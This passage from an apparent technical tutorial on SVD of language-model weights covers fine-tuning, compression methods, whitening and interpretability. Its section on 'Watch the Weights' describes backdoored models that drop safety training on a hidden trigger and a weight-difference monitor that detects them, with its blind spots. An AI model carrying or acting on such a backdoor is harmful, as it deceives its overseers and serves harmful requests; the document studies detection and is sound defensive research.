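*Fine-tuning* is further training of a finished model on a narrower task. Staats and colleagues fine-tuned BERT on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and deleted one decile of singular values at a time from all its matrices except the embeddings. Deleting the smallest decile before fine-tuning left the final accuracy within the error bars of five training runs, but deleting it after fine-tuning sharply reduced accuracy. Deleting the largest decile reduced accuracy in either order.

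The experiment doesn't establish the February 2025 version's conclusion that fine-tuning refines the model primarily through its small singular values. Fine-tuning has a chance to repair the damage from deletion only when the deletion comes first, so accuracy would differ between the two orders even if the small components had mattered just as much before fine-tuning. Deleting the smallest decile from Pythia's MLP matrices raised perplexity in a model that hadn't been fine-tuned, which suggests that small components can matter before fine-tuning. The published abstract claims only that after fine-tuning the smallest decile *can* be the third most influential of the ten.

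The importance of small singular values may also depend on how long fine-tuning lasts. *Task Dependent Importance of Small Singular Values During Fine-Tuning*, a small, unreviewed project by one person, found that the smallest singular values in the smaller model DistilBERT were critical early in fine-tuning and became less so with longer training. This result doesn't fit well with the idea that fine-tuning steadily stores what it learns in the directions with the smallest singular values.

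### When removing small components helps

Staats and colleagues present their results partly as an answer to *The Truth is in There* (Sharma, Ash and Misra, 2023), which found that deleting small components can improve a language model. Layer-selective rank reduction (LASER), the method introduced in that paper, replaces a chosen weight matrix in a trained model with a truncated version. It needs no further training and adds no parameters. Across a range of models and data sets, the truncated model often did significantly better than the original.

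The two findings are compatible, partly because the interventions differ. LASER searches for a layer and a type of matrix where truncation helps, whereas Staats and colleagues deleted components from every matrix of a type, or from nearly the whole model. The small components of one matrix can hurt performance on a particular task while those of many other matrices in the same model are useful.

Perplexity depends on the probability of every token in ordinary text, while accuracy on a question depends only on which answer is most probable. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.30 and a common wrong answer 0.35. If truncation lowers these to 0.28 and 0.20, the model now answers correctly, although its loss on the correct token rises from 1.20 to 1.27.

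Staats and colleagues prefer an explanation based on fine-tuning. They point out that Sharma and colleagues tested models without fine-tuning them further, whereas an earlier study that found small singular values essential had fine-tuned before pruning. They add that training a model to behave well can worsen its performance on some tasks, so deleting small components might improve test scores by undoing some of that training. None of their experiments tests this, and the BoolQ comparison is open to the objection about repair. Still, the possibility is a sensible reason to recheck a model's safety behaviour after compressing it, even if its benchmark scores have gone up.

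### Decomposing a weight change

If the question is what fine-tuning did, the spectrum of the fine-tuned matrix is a poor place to look. It is better to subtract the original weights and decompose the difference,

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} .$$

Subtracting one matrix from the other cancels everything they share, including whatever remains of the initial random numbers. In the BERT-sized example, a rank-one change with a strength of 0.2 would be invisible in the spectrum of the full matrix, where the threshold for an outlier is 0.78. In $\Delta W$, that change is the leading component unless there was a larger one. Gentile and colleagues used the same subtraction to find flower and dog directions in fine-tuned versions of CLIP.

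*Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) uses this idea to monitor language models. One of its targets is the *backdoor*, a hidden trigger phrase that makes a model drop its safety training and comply with harmful requests. Someone who downloads a fine-tuned model usually has neither the fine-tuning data nor an example of the trigger, so the activations they can collect may contain no sign of the backdoor.

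For every layer, the method decomposes the change in the attention output matrix and in the MLP output matrix, and keeps the top 20 write directions from each, for a total of 40 per layer. As the model runs, the monitor computes the cosine between each token's activation and every direction, and records the lowest and highest values seen so far for each direction. It flags any input whose cosine falls outside a direction's range, then widens the range to include it. The directions come from the weights alone, but Zhong and Raghunathan set the normal ranges using ordinary conversations from two public collections, WildChat and UltraChat.

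If ordinary inputs arrive in random order, the $n$th input has about a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum along any one direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the false positive rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. A model with 32 layers has 1,280 directions, so this bound falls to 1% only after 256,000 inputs. The actual rate can be much lower, because one unusual input often sets several records at once.

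The tests covered nine backdoor setups, including models fine-tuned in full, models fine-tuned with a low-rank method, and models with poisoned human-feedback training. The monitor flagged 93% to 100% of completions with a trigger the first time a trigger appeared, and flagged less than 1% of harmless inputs.

Results varied more for three models trained to "unlearn" a topic, such as Harry Potter or hazardous knowledge about biology and computer security. The monitor detected between 36.21% and 95.42% of questions about the unlearned topic, depending on the model. Steering along the directions partly restored the hazardous knowledge in one model, which suggests that unlearning had blocked access to the knowledge without erasing it.

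### Ten examples of a trigger

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, Zhong and Raghunathan compared the weight change with PCA of the activations on a single poisoned model. They used 313 harmful prompts, a harmless counterpart for each, and copies of the harmful prompts with the trigger added. PCA separated the triggered prompts from the rest when the activation matrix included all 313 of them, but failed when it included only ten.

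The variance formula for classes predicts such a failure. A class that makes up a share $\pi$ of the rows and lies at a distance $\delta$ from the mean of the others adds $\pi(1-\pi)\delta^2$ to the variance. This is $0.22\,\delta^2$ with 313 triggered prompts out of 939, but only $0.015\,\delta^2$, about 14 times less, with 10 out of 636. Inputs that trigger a real backdoor would be rarer still in ordinary use. However, training can give a rare trigger a large effect on the weights, so the monitor can watch for it before it appears in an input.

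The twelfth write direction of the weight change in layer 4's attention output separated the triggered prompts cleanly and didn't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. But the size of its singular value wouldn't have singled it out in advance, and a search over hundreds of directions is likely to find some that separate two groups well. The monitor's detection rates are better evidence because it tracks all the directions together and doesn't depend on picking the right one.

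Zhong and Raghunathan also applied the method to the released chat versions of OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, without knowing what they would find. The directions suggested that fine-tuning had prioritised several things, including mathematical problem solving, emoji, Chinese ideological content and writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They confirmed some of these from the models' behaviour, such as unprompted step-by-step reasoning. For OLMo, whose fine-tuning data are public, they could also look for relevant examples in the data. This is an unusually good check because it compares the interpretation of a direction with what the model was trained on.

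The method needs the base model. When Zhong and Raghunathan decomposed the fine-tuned weights directly, detection was perfect for some models and close to random for others. The method also covers only the largest singular values, so it may miss an important change associated with smaller ones.

A model fine-tuned to classify texts can learn a shortcut, such as judging a comment as toxic because it mentions a particular group. *Shortcuts in the Tail* tested three models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters on four classification benchmarks and found that keeping only the top components of $\Delta W$ reduced reliance on the shortcut in every case. This cut the gap between groups by up to a factor of five and lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points. The paper's explanation is that the top components hold the task and the tail holds the shortcut response. As this explanation predicts,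 truncation made the model fall back to the base model when fine-tuning had only a shortcut to learn. If a shortcut is in the tail, a monitor that watches only the top directions could miss it.

### Intruder dimensions

Full fine-tuning can change every entry of a weight matrix. *Low-rank adaptation*, or LoRA, is a cheaper method that freezes the original matrix and learns a change of the form

$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}\, B A,$$

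where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $\alpha$ sets the scale. The change therefore has at most $r$ non-zero singular values. For a LoRA model with a rank of 20 or less, the monitor described above watches every write direction of the change in the matrices it covers.

In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) asked whether the two methods reach the same kind of solution. They decomposed the weight matrix before and after fine-tuning, rather than the change between them, and compared the singular vectors. They call a singular vector of the fine-tuned matrix an *intruder dimension* if its cosine with every singular vector of the original is below a threshold $\epsilon$. They usually examined the ten vectors with the largest singular values in each matrix, and they counted intruder dimensions at many thresholds. The largest cosine is the same kind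 of measure as the overlap $O_k$, so for a random direction in 768 dimensions it would be about 0.12.

The experiments used RoBERTa-base fine-tuned on six classification tasks, LLaMA2 7B fine-tuned on code or mathematics, and the original LLaMA 7B fine-tuned to follow instructions. LoRA consistently produced intruder dimensions in RoBERTa up to rank 16 and in LLaMA2 up to at least rank 256. Full fine-tuning almost never produced any among the top ten vectors, even with thresholds between 0.6 and 0.9. The mathematics model trained with LoRA at rank 2,048 also had none and closely resembled the fully fine-tuned one. Four variants of LoRA also produced intruder dimensions, and changing the random seed made no difference.

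The effect of a fine-tuning change depends on its rank, as a calculation with the BERT-sized random matrix shows. Suppose fine-tuning makes a change with a Frobenius norm of 5. If the change has rank one, it adds a component with a singular value of 5, far above the existing maximum of 1.66, so the leading write direction of the new matrix is almost exactly the one that fine-tuning added. If the same total change is spread at random over all the entries, each entry moves by about 0.003 and the largest singular value of the change is only 0.27. This can't create a new leading component, and it barely rotates singular vectors whose values are well separated. Full fine-tuning isn't random, but it can spread its changes out.

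The definition has a weakness because singular vectors with nearly equal singular values are unstable. An equal mixture of ten original vectors has a cosine of only 0.32 with each of them, so a threshold of 0.5 would count it as an intruder even though it lies entirely in their span. Measuring how much of a new vector lies in the span of the original leading vectors would distinguish such mixtures from new directions. Mixing probably isn't the main explanation for the LoRA results, since it could also occur in fully fine-tuned models, which have almost no intruders. As training went on, the intruders' singular values rose step by step and their directions kept changing.

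Shuttleworth and colleagues then tested whether intruder dimensions affect a model's behaviour. Fine-tuning usually makes a model somewhat worse at predicting the text it was first trained on, an effect called *forgetting*. Models fine-tuned with LoRA generally forgot less than fully fine-tuned models, even when both reached the same accuracy on the new task, but they forgot more with some choices of learning rate and $\alpha$. When these settings were held fixed, the models that generalised best had the fewest intruder dimensions.

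To test whether this correlation was causal, the researchers scaled down the singular values of the high-ranking intruder dimensions after fine-tuning and left the other components alone. Loss on the original kind of text fell considerably, while performance on the new task dropped only slightly. Scaling down other singular values did not have this effect. When fine-tuned on several tasks in a row, LoRA models accumulated intruder dimensions and tended to forget more of the earlier tasks than fully fine-tuned models did.

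## Weighting a weight matrix by the data it receives

The two rankings of the three-coordinate layer disagreed because a weight SVD uses only the weights and PCA uses only the inputs. A third decomposition uses both. For any chosen rank, it finds the matrix of that rank whose outputs differ least from the original layer's on the inputs the layer receives.

### Deriving the weighted decomposition

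Let the inputs have mean zero and an invertible covariance $C$, and let $W'$ be a replacement for $W$ with rank $k$ or less. The trace formula given earlier for the average squared output error can be rewritten as a Frobenius norm:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert Wx - W'x\rVert^2 = \operatorname{tr}\!\big((W-W')\,C\,(W-W')^\top\big) = \big\lVert WC^{1/2} - W'C^{1/2}\big\rVert_F^2 ,$$

where $C^{1/2}$ is the symmetric matrix whose square is $C$. The last expression is an ordinary Frobenius distance, so the Eckart–Young theorem applies to $WC^{1/2}$. Multiplying by an invertible matrix doesn't change the rank, so minimising this distance also gives the best $W'$. The procedure is to compute the SVD of $WC^{1/2}$, keep the first $k$ terms and multiply the result on the right by $C^{-1/2}$ to undo the weighting.

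To see what the components mean, write $WC^{1/2} = \sum_i s_i\, a_i b_i^\top$ and let $r_i = C^{-1/2} b_i$. Then

$$Wx = \sum_i s_i\,(r_i \cdot x)\,a_i .$$

This has the same form as the ordinary SVD, and the write directions $a_i$ are still perpendicular unit vectors. The read directions $r_i$ usually aren't perpendicular, but the amounts $r_i \cdot x$ are uncorrelated over the data and each has a variance of one. So $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the layer's output along $a_i$. The $a_i$ are the eigenvectors of the output covariance $WCW^\top$, which means the weighted SVD amounts to PCA on the layer's outputs, together with the input direction that produces each component.

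### The third ranking

The example layer had $W = \mathrm{diag}(10, 1, 3)$ and inputs with standard deviations of 0.1, 5 and 4. Multiplying each weight by the standard deviation of its input gives $WC^{1/2} = \mathrm{diag}(1, 5, 12)$. The diagonal entries are the standard deviations of the three outputs, and their squares add up to 170.

| Method | Coordinate it ranks first | Share of output variance kept |
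|---|---|---|
| SVD of the weights | First | 1/170, or 0.6% |
| PCA on the inputs | Second | 25/170, or 14.7% |
| Weighted SVD | Third | 144/170, or 84.7% |

The third coordinate is second in both of the other rankings, but its weight and spread are both fairly large. Rescaling the inputs doesn't affect this result. Multiplying the first coordinate by 100 and dividing its weight by 100 reversed the other two rankings, but the product for that coordinate is still $0.1 \times 10 = 1$.

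In this example, all three methods choose among the same axes. When inputs are correlated, the weighted SVD can find directions that neither of the other methods finds. If $W = \mathrm{diag}(2, 1)$ and the two inputs have variance 1 and correlation 0.9, keeping one component preserves 80% of the output variance with the weight SVD, 95% with PCA on the inputs and 96.9% with the weighted SVD.

The component that the weighted SVD keeps has a read direction $r_1$ proportional to $(0.82, 0.19)$, so the layer relies mainly on the first coordinate. But the input pattern that typically accompanies a high reading is $C r_1 \approx (1.00, 0.93)$, with both coordinates high, because they usually rise together. Thus $r_1$ describes what the layer measures, while $C r_1$ describes what the input typically looks like when the component is active. The attended features in the toy attention heads differed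 from the trained singular vectors by the same kind of multiplication.

### Inputs with a nonzero mean

If the inputs have mean $\mu$ and $D = W - W'$ is the part that truncation removes, the average squared error becomes

$$\operatorname{tr}(D\,C\,D^\top) + \lVert D\mu\rVert^2 .$$

Weighting by the uncentred matrix $C + \mu\mu^\top$ instead of the covariance $C$ then gives the best rank-$k$ matrix. Another option is to keep weighting by $C$ and add the constant $D\mu$ to the layer's output, which restores the average output exactly without using any of the rank.

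The two options can select different components. Suppose the first input in the three-coordinate example has a mean of 2, so that its output has a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 1. The uncentred weighting puts this coordinate first, because its mean squared output is 401, compared with 25 and 144 for the others. Keeping only that coordinate leaves an average squared error of 169. The centred weighting selects the third coordinate instead, and keeping that one while restoring the other means with a constant leaves an error of 26.

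The centred version is usually better for interpretation, since a constant output doesn't distinguish one input from another. Compression methods often use the uncentred version, in which case the leading component may mostly reproduce the average output.

### Compression as a test

Researchers who compress language models have tested this weighting on a large scale. They keep $k$ singular components of each $m \times n$ weight matrix and store them as two thin matrices, which takes $k(m+n)$ numbers instead of $mn$. For a square matrix, this saves space only when $k$ is less than half the width. Removing 20% of a square matrix's parameters means discarding 60% of its singular components, and removing 60% means discarding 80%.

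*SVD-LLM* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) compares four ways to choose which components of LLaMA 7B's weight matrices to keep. Plain SVD truncates the weights directly. FWSVD first scales them by an estimate of how much each parameter affects the loss. ASVD scales each column of a weight matrix by the average absolute value of the input it multiplies. The paper's own method, also called SVD-LLM, uses the full uncentred matrix of input products, $XX^\top$, where the columns of $X$ are inputs from a small *calibration set* of ordinary text.

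ASVD's diagonal scaling accounts for differences in input size but not for correlations between inputs. In the two-coordinate example above, both inputs have the same average size, so the scaling changes nothing and ASVD keeps the same 80% as plain SVD. Wang and colleagues give a case where dropping ASVD's smallest singular value, 0.1, causes an output error of 1.1, while dropping the next smallest, 0.9, causes an error of 0.7. With the full weighting, the output error from dropping one component equals its singular value.

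The table shows perplexity on WikiText-2, where the original model scores 5.68. SVD-LLM also has a step that updates the remaining weights, but its row shows results with the weighting alone.

| Parameters removed | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain SVD | 20,061 | 13,103 | 52,489 | 131,715 | 105,474 |
| FWSVD | 1,727 | 20,127 | 18,156 | 24,391 | 32,194 |
| ASVD | 11.14 | 51 | 1,407 | 15,358 | 57,057 |
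| SVD-LLM, weighting only | 7.94 | 9.56 | 13.73 | 26.11 | 66.62 |

LLaMA's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of 32,000. Plain SVD produces a higher perplexity than that once it removes 40% of the parameters. The methods remove the same number of parameters, so the difference in perplexity comes from which directions they keep. For this model, the largest singular components of the weights are a very poor summary of what its layers do with text.

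Plain SVD fails less badly in larger models. With 20% of the parameters removed, perplexity falls from 20,061 for the 7B model to 946 for 13B, 54 for 30B and 11.27 for 65B. SVD-LLM keeps perplexity between 5.63 and 7.94 on all four.

The advantage over ASVD also depends on the test text. Both methods used WikiText-2 for calibration and for the main test. With 20% of the parameters removed, SVD-LLM scored 16.22 on Penn Treebank and 15.84 on the web text collection C4, barely better than ASVD's 16.55 and 15.93. Calibrating SVD-LLM on C4 instead improved these scores to 14.63 and 13.77, but its WikiText-2 score rose from 7.94 to 8.62. The weighted decomposition therefore partly reflects the calibration text. With 40% or more of the parameters removed, SVD-LLM scored far better than ASVD on all three collections.

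### Truncating outputs instead of weights

*Dobi-SVD* (Wang, Ke and colleagues, 2025) argues for truncating a layer's output activations directly, and presents this as fundamentally different from weighting the weights. In the paper's test on LLaMA 7B, this gave perplexities of 6.36, 8.85 and 20.71 with 20%, 40% and 60% of the parameters removed, better than any row in the table above.

For a fixed data set, however, the two approaches have the same solution because, as derived above, the best low-rank $W'$ projects the layer's outputs onto their leading principal components. Truncating activations can do better only if the directions change from one batch of text to the next, as they do when each batch gets its own SVD, but a single stored weight matrix has fixed directions. After Dobi-SVD converts its result into fixed weights, its perplexities without its additional storage scheme are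 8.54, 13.54 and 46.18, close to SVD-LLM's.

### Errors that pass through later layers

Each layer's weighting is based on the inputs it receives in the original model. Compressing the earlier layers changes their outputs slightly, so the later layers receive different inputs. *AA-SVD* (Sinha and Fleuret, 2026) compares several ways of handling this. If $X$ holds the original inputs and $X'$ the inputs after the earlier layers have changed, one can match $W'X$ to $WX$, $W'X'$ to $WX'$, or $W'X'$ to $WX$. The last option uses the inputs that the compressed layer will receive but keeps the original output as the target. It also has an exact solution by SVD.

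The choice among these three objectives made little difference. With 20% of LLaMA 7B's parameters removed, they gave perplexities of 7.89, 8.22 and 7.68, while plain SVD gave about 20,000. Plain SVD's outputs were almost perpendicular to the original outputs from the first layers, whereas SVD-LLM's drifted away with depth. *Mitigating Error Propagation in Low-Rank Approximation of Large Models via Distribution-Aware Whitening* also addresses this drift, by updating the weighting as the inputs shift.

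Sinha and Fleuret then briefly trained the compressed matrices in each transformer block to reproduce the block's original output together. This lowered perplexity from about 20,000 to 7.35 for plain SVD, and from 7.89 to 6.89 for the version weighted by the original inputs. A good score after such training is therefore weak evidence that the original truncation kept the right directions, and comparisons made before training are more useful for interpretation.

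### From output error to the model's predictions

Even a perfect measure of one layer's output error doesn't show how much that error affects the model's behaviour, because later layers may suppress most of a large change or amplify a small one. Suppose that in the three-coordinate example, a unit change in the third output affects the model's predictions only a tenth as much as a unit change in either of the others. Weighted by this effect, the standard deviations of 1, 5 and 12 become 1, 5 and 1.2, so the second coordinate has the largest effect.

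Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues (2026), in *IO-SVD*, add this kind of weighting on the output side. They start from the KL divergence between the original and compressed models' predictions. If compression changes the logits $z$ by a small amount $\delta z$, the divergence is approximately

$$\tfrac12\,\delta z^\top H\,\delta z, \qquad H = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top,$$

where $p$ holds the original probabilities. Let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives that describes how the logits respond to this layer's output. The output changes by $Dx$, so $\delta z \approx JDx$. Averaging over tokens gives the objective

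$$\tfrac12\,\big\lVert G^{1/2}\,(W - W')\,R^{1/2}\big\rVert_F^2, \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[J^\top H J], \quad R = \mathbb{E}[xx^\top].$$

$R$ is the uncentred input matrix defined earlier, and $G$ measures how sensitive the predictions are to each output direction. The solution is to truncate the SVD of $G^{1/2}WR^{1/2}$ and then undo both weightings. Computing $G$ exactly would require every token in the vocabulary, so Abbasi and colleagues use only the most probable ones.

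The formula averages the inputs and the sensitivities separately, so its result can be far off when the two are related. Suppose that along some direction, half the tokens have an input of 10 and a sensitivity of 0, and the other half have an input of 1 and a sensitivity of 1. The true average of squared input times sensitivity is 0.5, but the product of the separate averages is $50.5 \times 0.5 \approx 25$. Tokens with massive activations could cause this error. The formula also assumes that the change to the matrix is small, which isn't true when most of its components are discarded.

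It still improves the results in practice. The next table gives perplexities on WikiText-2 for LLaMA 7B, leaving out versions that also store some numbers at lower precision.

| Parameters removed | SVD-LLM | Zero-sum SVD | IO-SVD | AA-SVD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.94 | 6.74 | 6.41 | 6.89 |
| 40% | 13.11 | 11.44 | 9.84 | 8.35 |
| 60% | 53.74 | 45.17 | 27.70 | 13.67 |

Zero-sum SVD is the fairest comparison for IO-SVD because it also uses loss estimates to decide how many components each layer keeps, but it weights only the input side. The gap between their results suggests that weighting the outputs helps, especially when little of the matrix remains. AA-SVD's lead at 40% and 60% comes largely from its training step. The SVD-LLM figure of 53.74 comes from the 2026 papers. The 2024 preprint of *SVD-LLM* reported 42.30 with the update step, which the published version replaced.

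These results are for a model from 2023, and newer models seem harder to compress. Sinha and Fleuret found that removing 40% of the parameters with SVD-LLM raised perplexity from 5.47 to 16.47 for LLaMA 2 7B and from 6.24 to 76.31 for Llama 3 8B.

The most recent successor, *GA-SVD* (2026), first compresses the model with SVD-LLM's weighting and uses the compressed model to generate text. It then computes the weighting for the final compression from the inputs and output gradients on that text. This makes sense for a model that will generate long answers, since its earlier mistakes become part of its input.

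### Correcting the components that remain

Safari and Hutter (2026), in *SVD-Surgeon*, use gradients in a different way. They keep SVD-LLM's directions but adjust the remaining singular values to make up for the ones that truncation removes. Let $\bar H$ describe how sharply the loss curves as the singular values change, with $S$ standing for the kept components and $T$ for the removed ones. The best adjustment to the kept values is then

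$$\delta\sigma_S = \bar H_{SS}^{-1}\,\bar H_{ST}\,\sigma_T .$$

Suppose two components both have a singular value of 1, and $\bar H$ has ones on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Removing only the second component would raise the loss by 0.5. Also increasing the first singular value from 1 to 1.5 would reduce that rise to 0.375, because the two components' effects partly overlap.

This correction also tests whether output error is the right measure. In SVD-LLM's weighted decomposition, the components contribute to the output error independently, so if output error were all that mattered, $\bar H$ would be a multiple of the identity and the correction would be zero. But with 60% of OPT 6.7B's parameters removed, the correction lowered the perplexity from 53.23 to 23.76, compared with 10.86 for the original model.

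Choosing which components to remove by their estimated effect on the loss, instead of by weighted singular value, made almost no further difference (23.39). Ranking by weighted singular value therefore seems to select nearly the right components from the available directions. It mainly fails to account for how the components interact in the rest of the model.

### Curvature and memorised text

Safari and Hutter also describe an earlier method, OBD-LLM, that gets a two-sided weighting from *Kronecker-factored approximate curvature*, or K-FAC. The curvature of the loss with respect to a weight matrix is a table with one row and one column for every weight. K-FAC approximates it with two much smaller matrices, one computed from the layer's inputs and the other from the gradients at its output. These two matrices have the same roles as $R$ and $G$.

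In 2025, Merullo and colleagues used K-FAC to study memorisation. They ranked the components of weight matrices by the curvature of the loss along each one, averaged over many texts. A direction used for one memorised passage may matter greatly for that passage but has little effect on the average, so it should have low curvature. Removing low-curvature components suppressed verbatim recitation of training text. It also made the models worse at arithmetic and recalling facts, but impaired logical reasoning less.

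By the same reasoning, every decomposition in this section can understate the importance of a direction that matters only for rare inputs, because those inputs contribute little to an average over ordinary text. If a backdoor's trigger never appears in the calibration set, the weighted SVD may rank the backdoor's direction near the bottom, even though fine-tuning changed the weights substantially in that direction.

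### Both sides of an attention score

A QK matrix takes an input on each side, so data can weight both sides without any gradients. Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*, score each singular component $k$ by

$$I_k = \sigma_k \sqrt{\operatorname{Var}(u_k \cdot x_i)\,\operatorname{Var}(v_k \cdot x_j)},$$

where $x_i$ is the destination token, $x_j$ is the source token and the variances are over tokens in calibration examples. They use variance because only differences between source tokens affect attention.

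That argument works for the source side but not for the destination side. If every destination token contains the same amount of $u_k$, the component still makes the head favour source tokens with more of $v_k$, whichever token is attending. The formula gives such a component a score of zero, although removing it could change attention considerably. Using the mean square on the destination side and the variance on the source side would avoid this.

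The method also keeps the QK matrix's singular vectors and only changes their order. Unlike the full weighting, it can't find new directions when the inputs are correlated.

The scores were still useful for finding layers with redundant components. In Llama 2 7B, truncating the QK matrices in layers 8 to 11, which the method had flagged, raised perplexity only from 5.47 to 5.58, while truncating those in layers 4 to 7, which it hadn't flagged, raised it to 8.11. Sanyal and colleagues present the method as an analysis tool because on its own it reduces a model's computation by only 0.8–1.5%.

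### Every SVD needs a measure of length

An SVD first finds the unit vector that a matrix stretches the most, so the result depends on how we measure length. The ordinary SVD measures an input's length as $\sqrt{x^\top x}$. The weighted SVD uses $\sqrt{x^\top C^{-1} x}$, which measures length in standard deviations of the data. In the three-coordinate example, the vectors of weighted length one along the three axes have ordinary lengths of 0.1, 5 and 4. The layer maps them to outputs of length 1, 5 and 12, so by the weighted measure it stretches the third the most.

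Plain SVD is therefore not a neutral default, because it measures length in whatever coordinates the model happens to use for its activations.

Changing the measure of length in this way is the same as whitening the inputs, the first step of ICA. Feucht describes three common ways to do it, which correspond to different matrices $S$ with $SS^\top = C$. The Cholesky decomposition gives a triangular matrix. PCA whitening uses the principal components as the new axes, and ZCA whitening rotates the result back to the original axes. The choice affects only the numerical stability of the weighted SVD, because the matrices differ by a rotation, which leaves the read directions $r_i$, the write directions $a_i$ and the values $s_i$ unchanged.

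Whitening also appears in several methods for editing models and studying concepts, but they don't all use the same covariance.

| Method | Vectors behind the covariance | Centred? |
|---|---|---|
| SVD-LLM | Inputs to the layer it compresses | No |
| ROME | Sampled inputs (*keys*) to the MLP matrix it edits | No |
| LEACE | Activations in the layer where it erases a concept | Yes |
| Causal inner product | Rows of the output matrix, one per token | Yes |

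**ROME**, by Meng and colleagues (2022), edits a fact by adding a rank-one matrix to an MLP weight matrix. Let $k$ be the key for the fact, $e$ the required change in the output and $M$ the uncentred matrix of products of ordinary keys. The change that produces $e$ for this key and disturbs the outputs for other keys as little as possible is

$$\Delta W = \frac{e\,(M^{-1}k)^\top}{k^\top M^{-1} k} .$$

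Feucht asks why the inverse appears only once, when whitening uses a square root and one would expect to undo it afterwards. Whitening the key contributes one factor of $M^{-1/2}$, converting the update back to the original coordinates contributes another, and their product is $M^{-1}$.

For example, let $M = \mathrm{diag}(25, 1)$ and $k = (1, 1)$. The formula gives an update that responds almost entirely to the second coordinate, where ordinary keys are typically much smaller. The average squared disturbance to other outputs is 0.96 times the squared length of $e$, compared with 6.5 times for an update that responds along the direction of $k$ itself.

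**LEACE**, by Belrose and colleagues (2023), removes a concept such as gender from activations by making the class averages equal. It whitens the activations, projects out the direction in which the classes differ, and undoes the whitening. Suppose two coordinates each have variance 1, their correlation is 0.9, and the class averages differ only in the first coordinate. An ordinary projection would set the first coordinate to a constant, which moves the activations by an average squared distance of 1. With whitening, the first coordinate becomes 0.9 times the second, plus a constant. This also makes the class averages equal, but it moves the activations by an average squared distance of only 0.19, because the second coordinate helps preserve variation unrelated to the class.

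The *causal inner product* comes from a 2024 paper by Park and colleagues on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent concepts as directions. It uses the covariance of the output matrix's rows, which depends only on the weights. Each token in the vocabulary has one row, so rare tokens count as much as common ones. Feucht reports that in the paper's experiments, directions for concepts that seem unrelated become perpendicular under this inner product. Feucht also suggests that the same approach might work for other matrices that expand the residual stream, such as MLP input matrices.

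The choice of inner product can greatly change the angle between two directions. With the same two correlated coordinates, the axes $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ are perpendicular under the ordinary dot product, but after whitening the cosine between them is −0.9. So whether a model represents two concepts by perpendicular directions depends on the inner product, and on the data or weights used to define it.

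## Features of the activations or features of the model

Even with a sensible measure of length, a decomposition can return directions that the model never uses. Some interpretability researchers consider this a basic problem with methods that study one layer's activations in isolation, such as PCA and sparse autoencoders. They distinguish *features of the activations*, which help describe how the activations are distributed, from *features of the model*, which the model uses in its computations. The two may coincide, but a method can describe the activations well without finding the features the model uses.

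### Structure that the model ignores

Activations are transformed inputs, so they contain many of the statistical patterns in the data. A model of limited size can't learn to use all of these patterns. A method that uses only one layer's activations has no information about which patterns later layers use, so some of the features it returns will probably be patterns in the data that the model doesn't use.

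Suppose a layer outputs two numbers, $x$ and $y$, each with a variance of 1 and with a correlation of 0.9, and the rest of the model processes them separately. PCA returns the directions $(1,1)$, with 95% of the variance, and $(1,-1)$, with 5%. These directions accurately describe the activations, but not how the model uses them.

A model's own computations can also create structure that the model doesn't use. Let $x$ follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and let two neurons compute $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$. The next layer adds them to get $|x|$, so variation along $(1,-1)$ doesn't affect its output. PCA still ranks $(1,-1)$ first, with 73% of the variance, because the difference between the neurons is $x$, which varies more than their sum, $|x|$.

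In a network this small, the output weights show which direction the model uses, because they form a matrix with a single read direction. PCA on the gradients of the output with respect to the neurons would also find this direction, since the gradient is $(1,1)$ for every input. Finding the model's features is harder in a layer that computes many functions in superposition. For example, an MLP might use 40,000 neurons to compute 80,000 functions, with ten neurons per function, and write the results to a 10,000-dimensional stream. The neurons' activations would contain many directions that no later layer reads, and the output matrix would have at most 10,000 singular components, too few for each of the 80,000 functions to have its own.

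Sparse autoencoders can combine properties that the model uses separately. Suppose a model represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and later layers read colour and shape separately. An autoencoder that minimises the number of active features will learn one feature for each of the four objects, because then only one feature is active at a time instead of two. PCA can make the opposite mistake and return colour and shape even if later layers respond only to red squares. This happens when colour and shape vary independently along perpendicular directions, and by different amounts.

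The same can happen with a continuous quantity. If activations follow a curve, a sparse autoencoder may divide it into 500 short segments, while the model uses 100 directions that cover some parts of the curve coarsely and others finely. In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, autoencoders find a family of features like this that track a token's position in the text. This finding does not show whether later layers divide up positions in the same way.

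### How far the argument goes

One reply is that a description can be useful even if the model divides things up differently. Knowing that a model represents red squares is much better than knowing nothing, and the effects of "red" can be worked out from those of red squares and red circles. Proponents of the argument answer that the same could be said of individual neurons. Neurons reproduce the activations perfectly, and every feature is some combination of them, yet few people think a list of neuron values explains a model. This answer is only partly convincing, because people can often interpret an autoencoder's features more easily than neurons. That may be enough for summarising what a model represents, but the units the model uses matter more if the aim is to explain a computation or change it precisely.

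Another reply is that researchers can change the activations along a feature and see whether the output changes. This can expose a feature the model ignores, but a direction that is merely close to one the model uses will usually affect the output too.

Saying what a mechanism is about requires some data, even if the mechanism itself is in the weights. A classifier that separates A from B might be harmless or dangerous depending on what A and B are, and its weights could be identical in both cases.

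The argument's proponents concede that it isn't conclusive, and they don't claim that sparse autoencoders always merge features. If three colours and three shapes were active at once, there would be nine active combinations but only six separate features, so sparsity would favour the separate ones. Their evidence consists mostly of constructed examples and the observation that an autoencoder's features depend heavily on its training data. The argument establishes that describing activations well is not evidence that the model uses a feature, but it doesn't establish how often real models fail to use features that describe their activations well.

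### Three mechanisms in one small matrix

Decomposing the weights avoids patterns that exist only in the data, but it doesn't follow that singular components are the parts the model computes with. Call a part of the weights a *mechanism* if it does one job and the model needs it on some inputs but not others. Suppose training has built three mechanisms into a single matrix:

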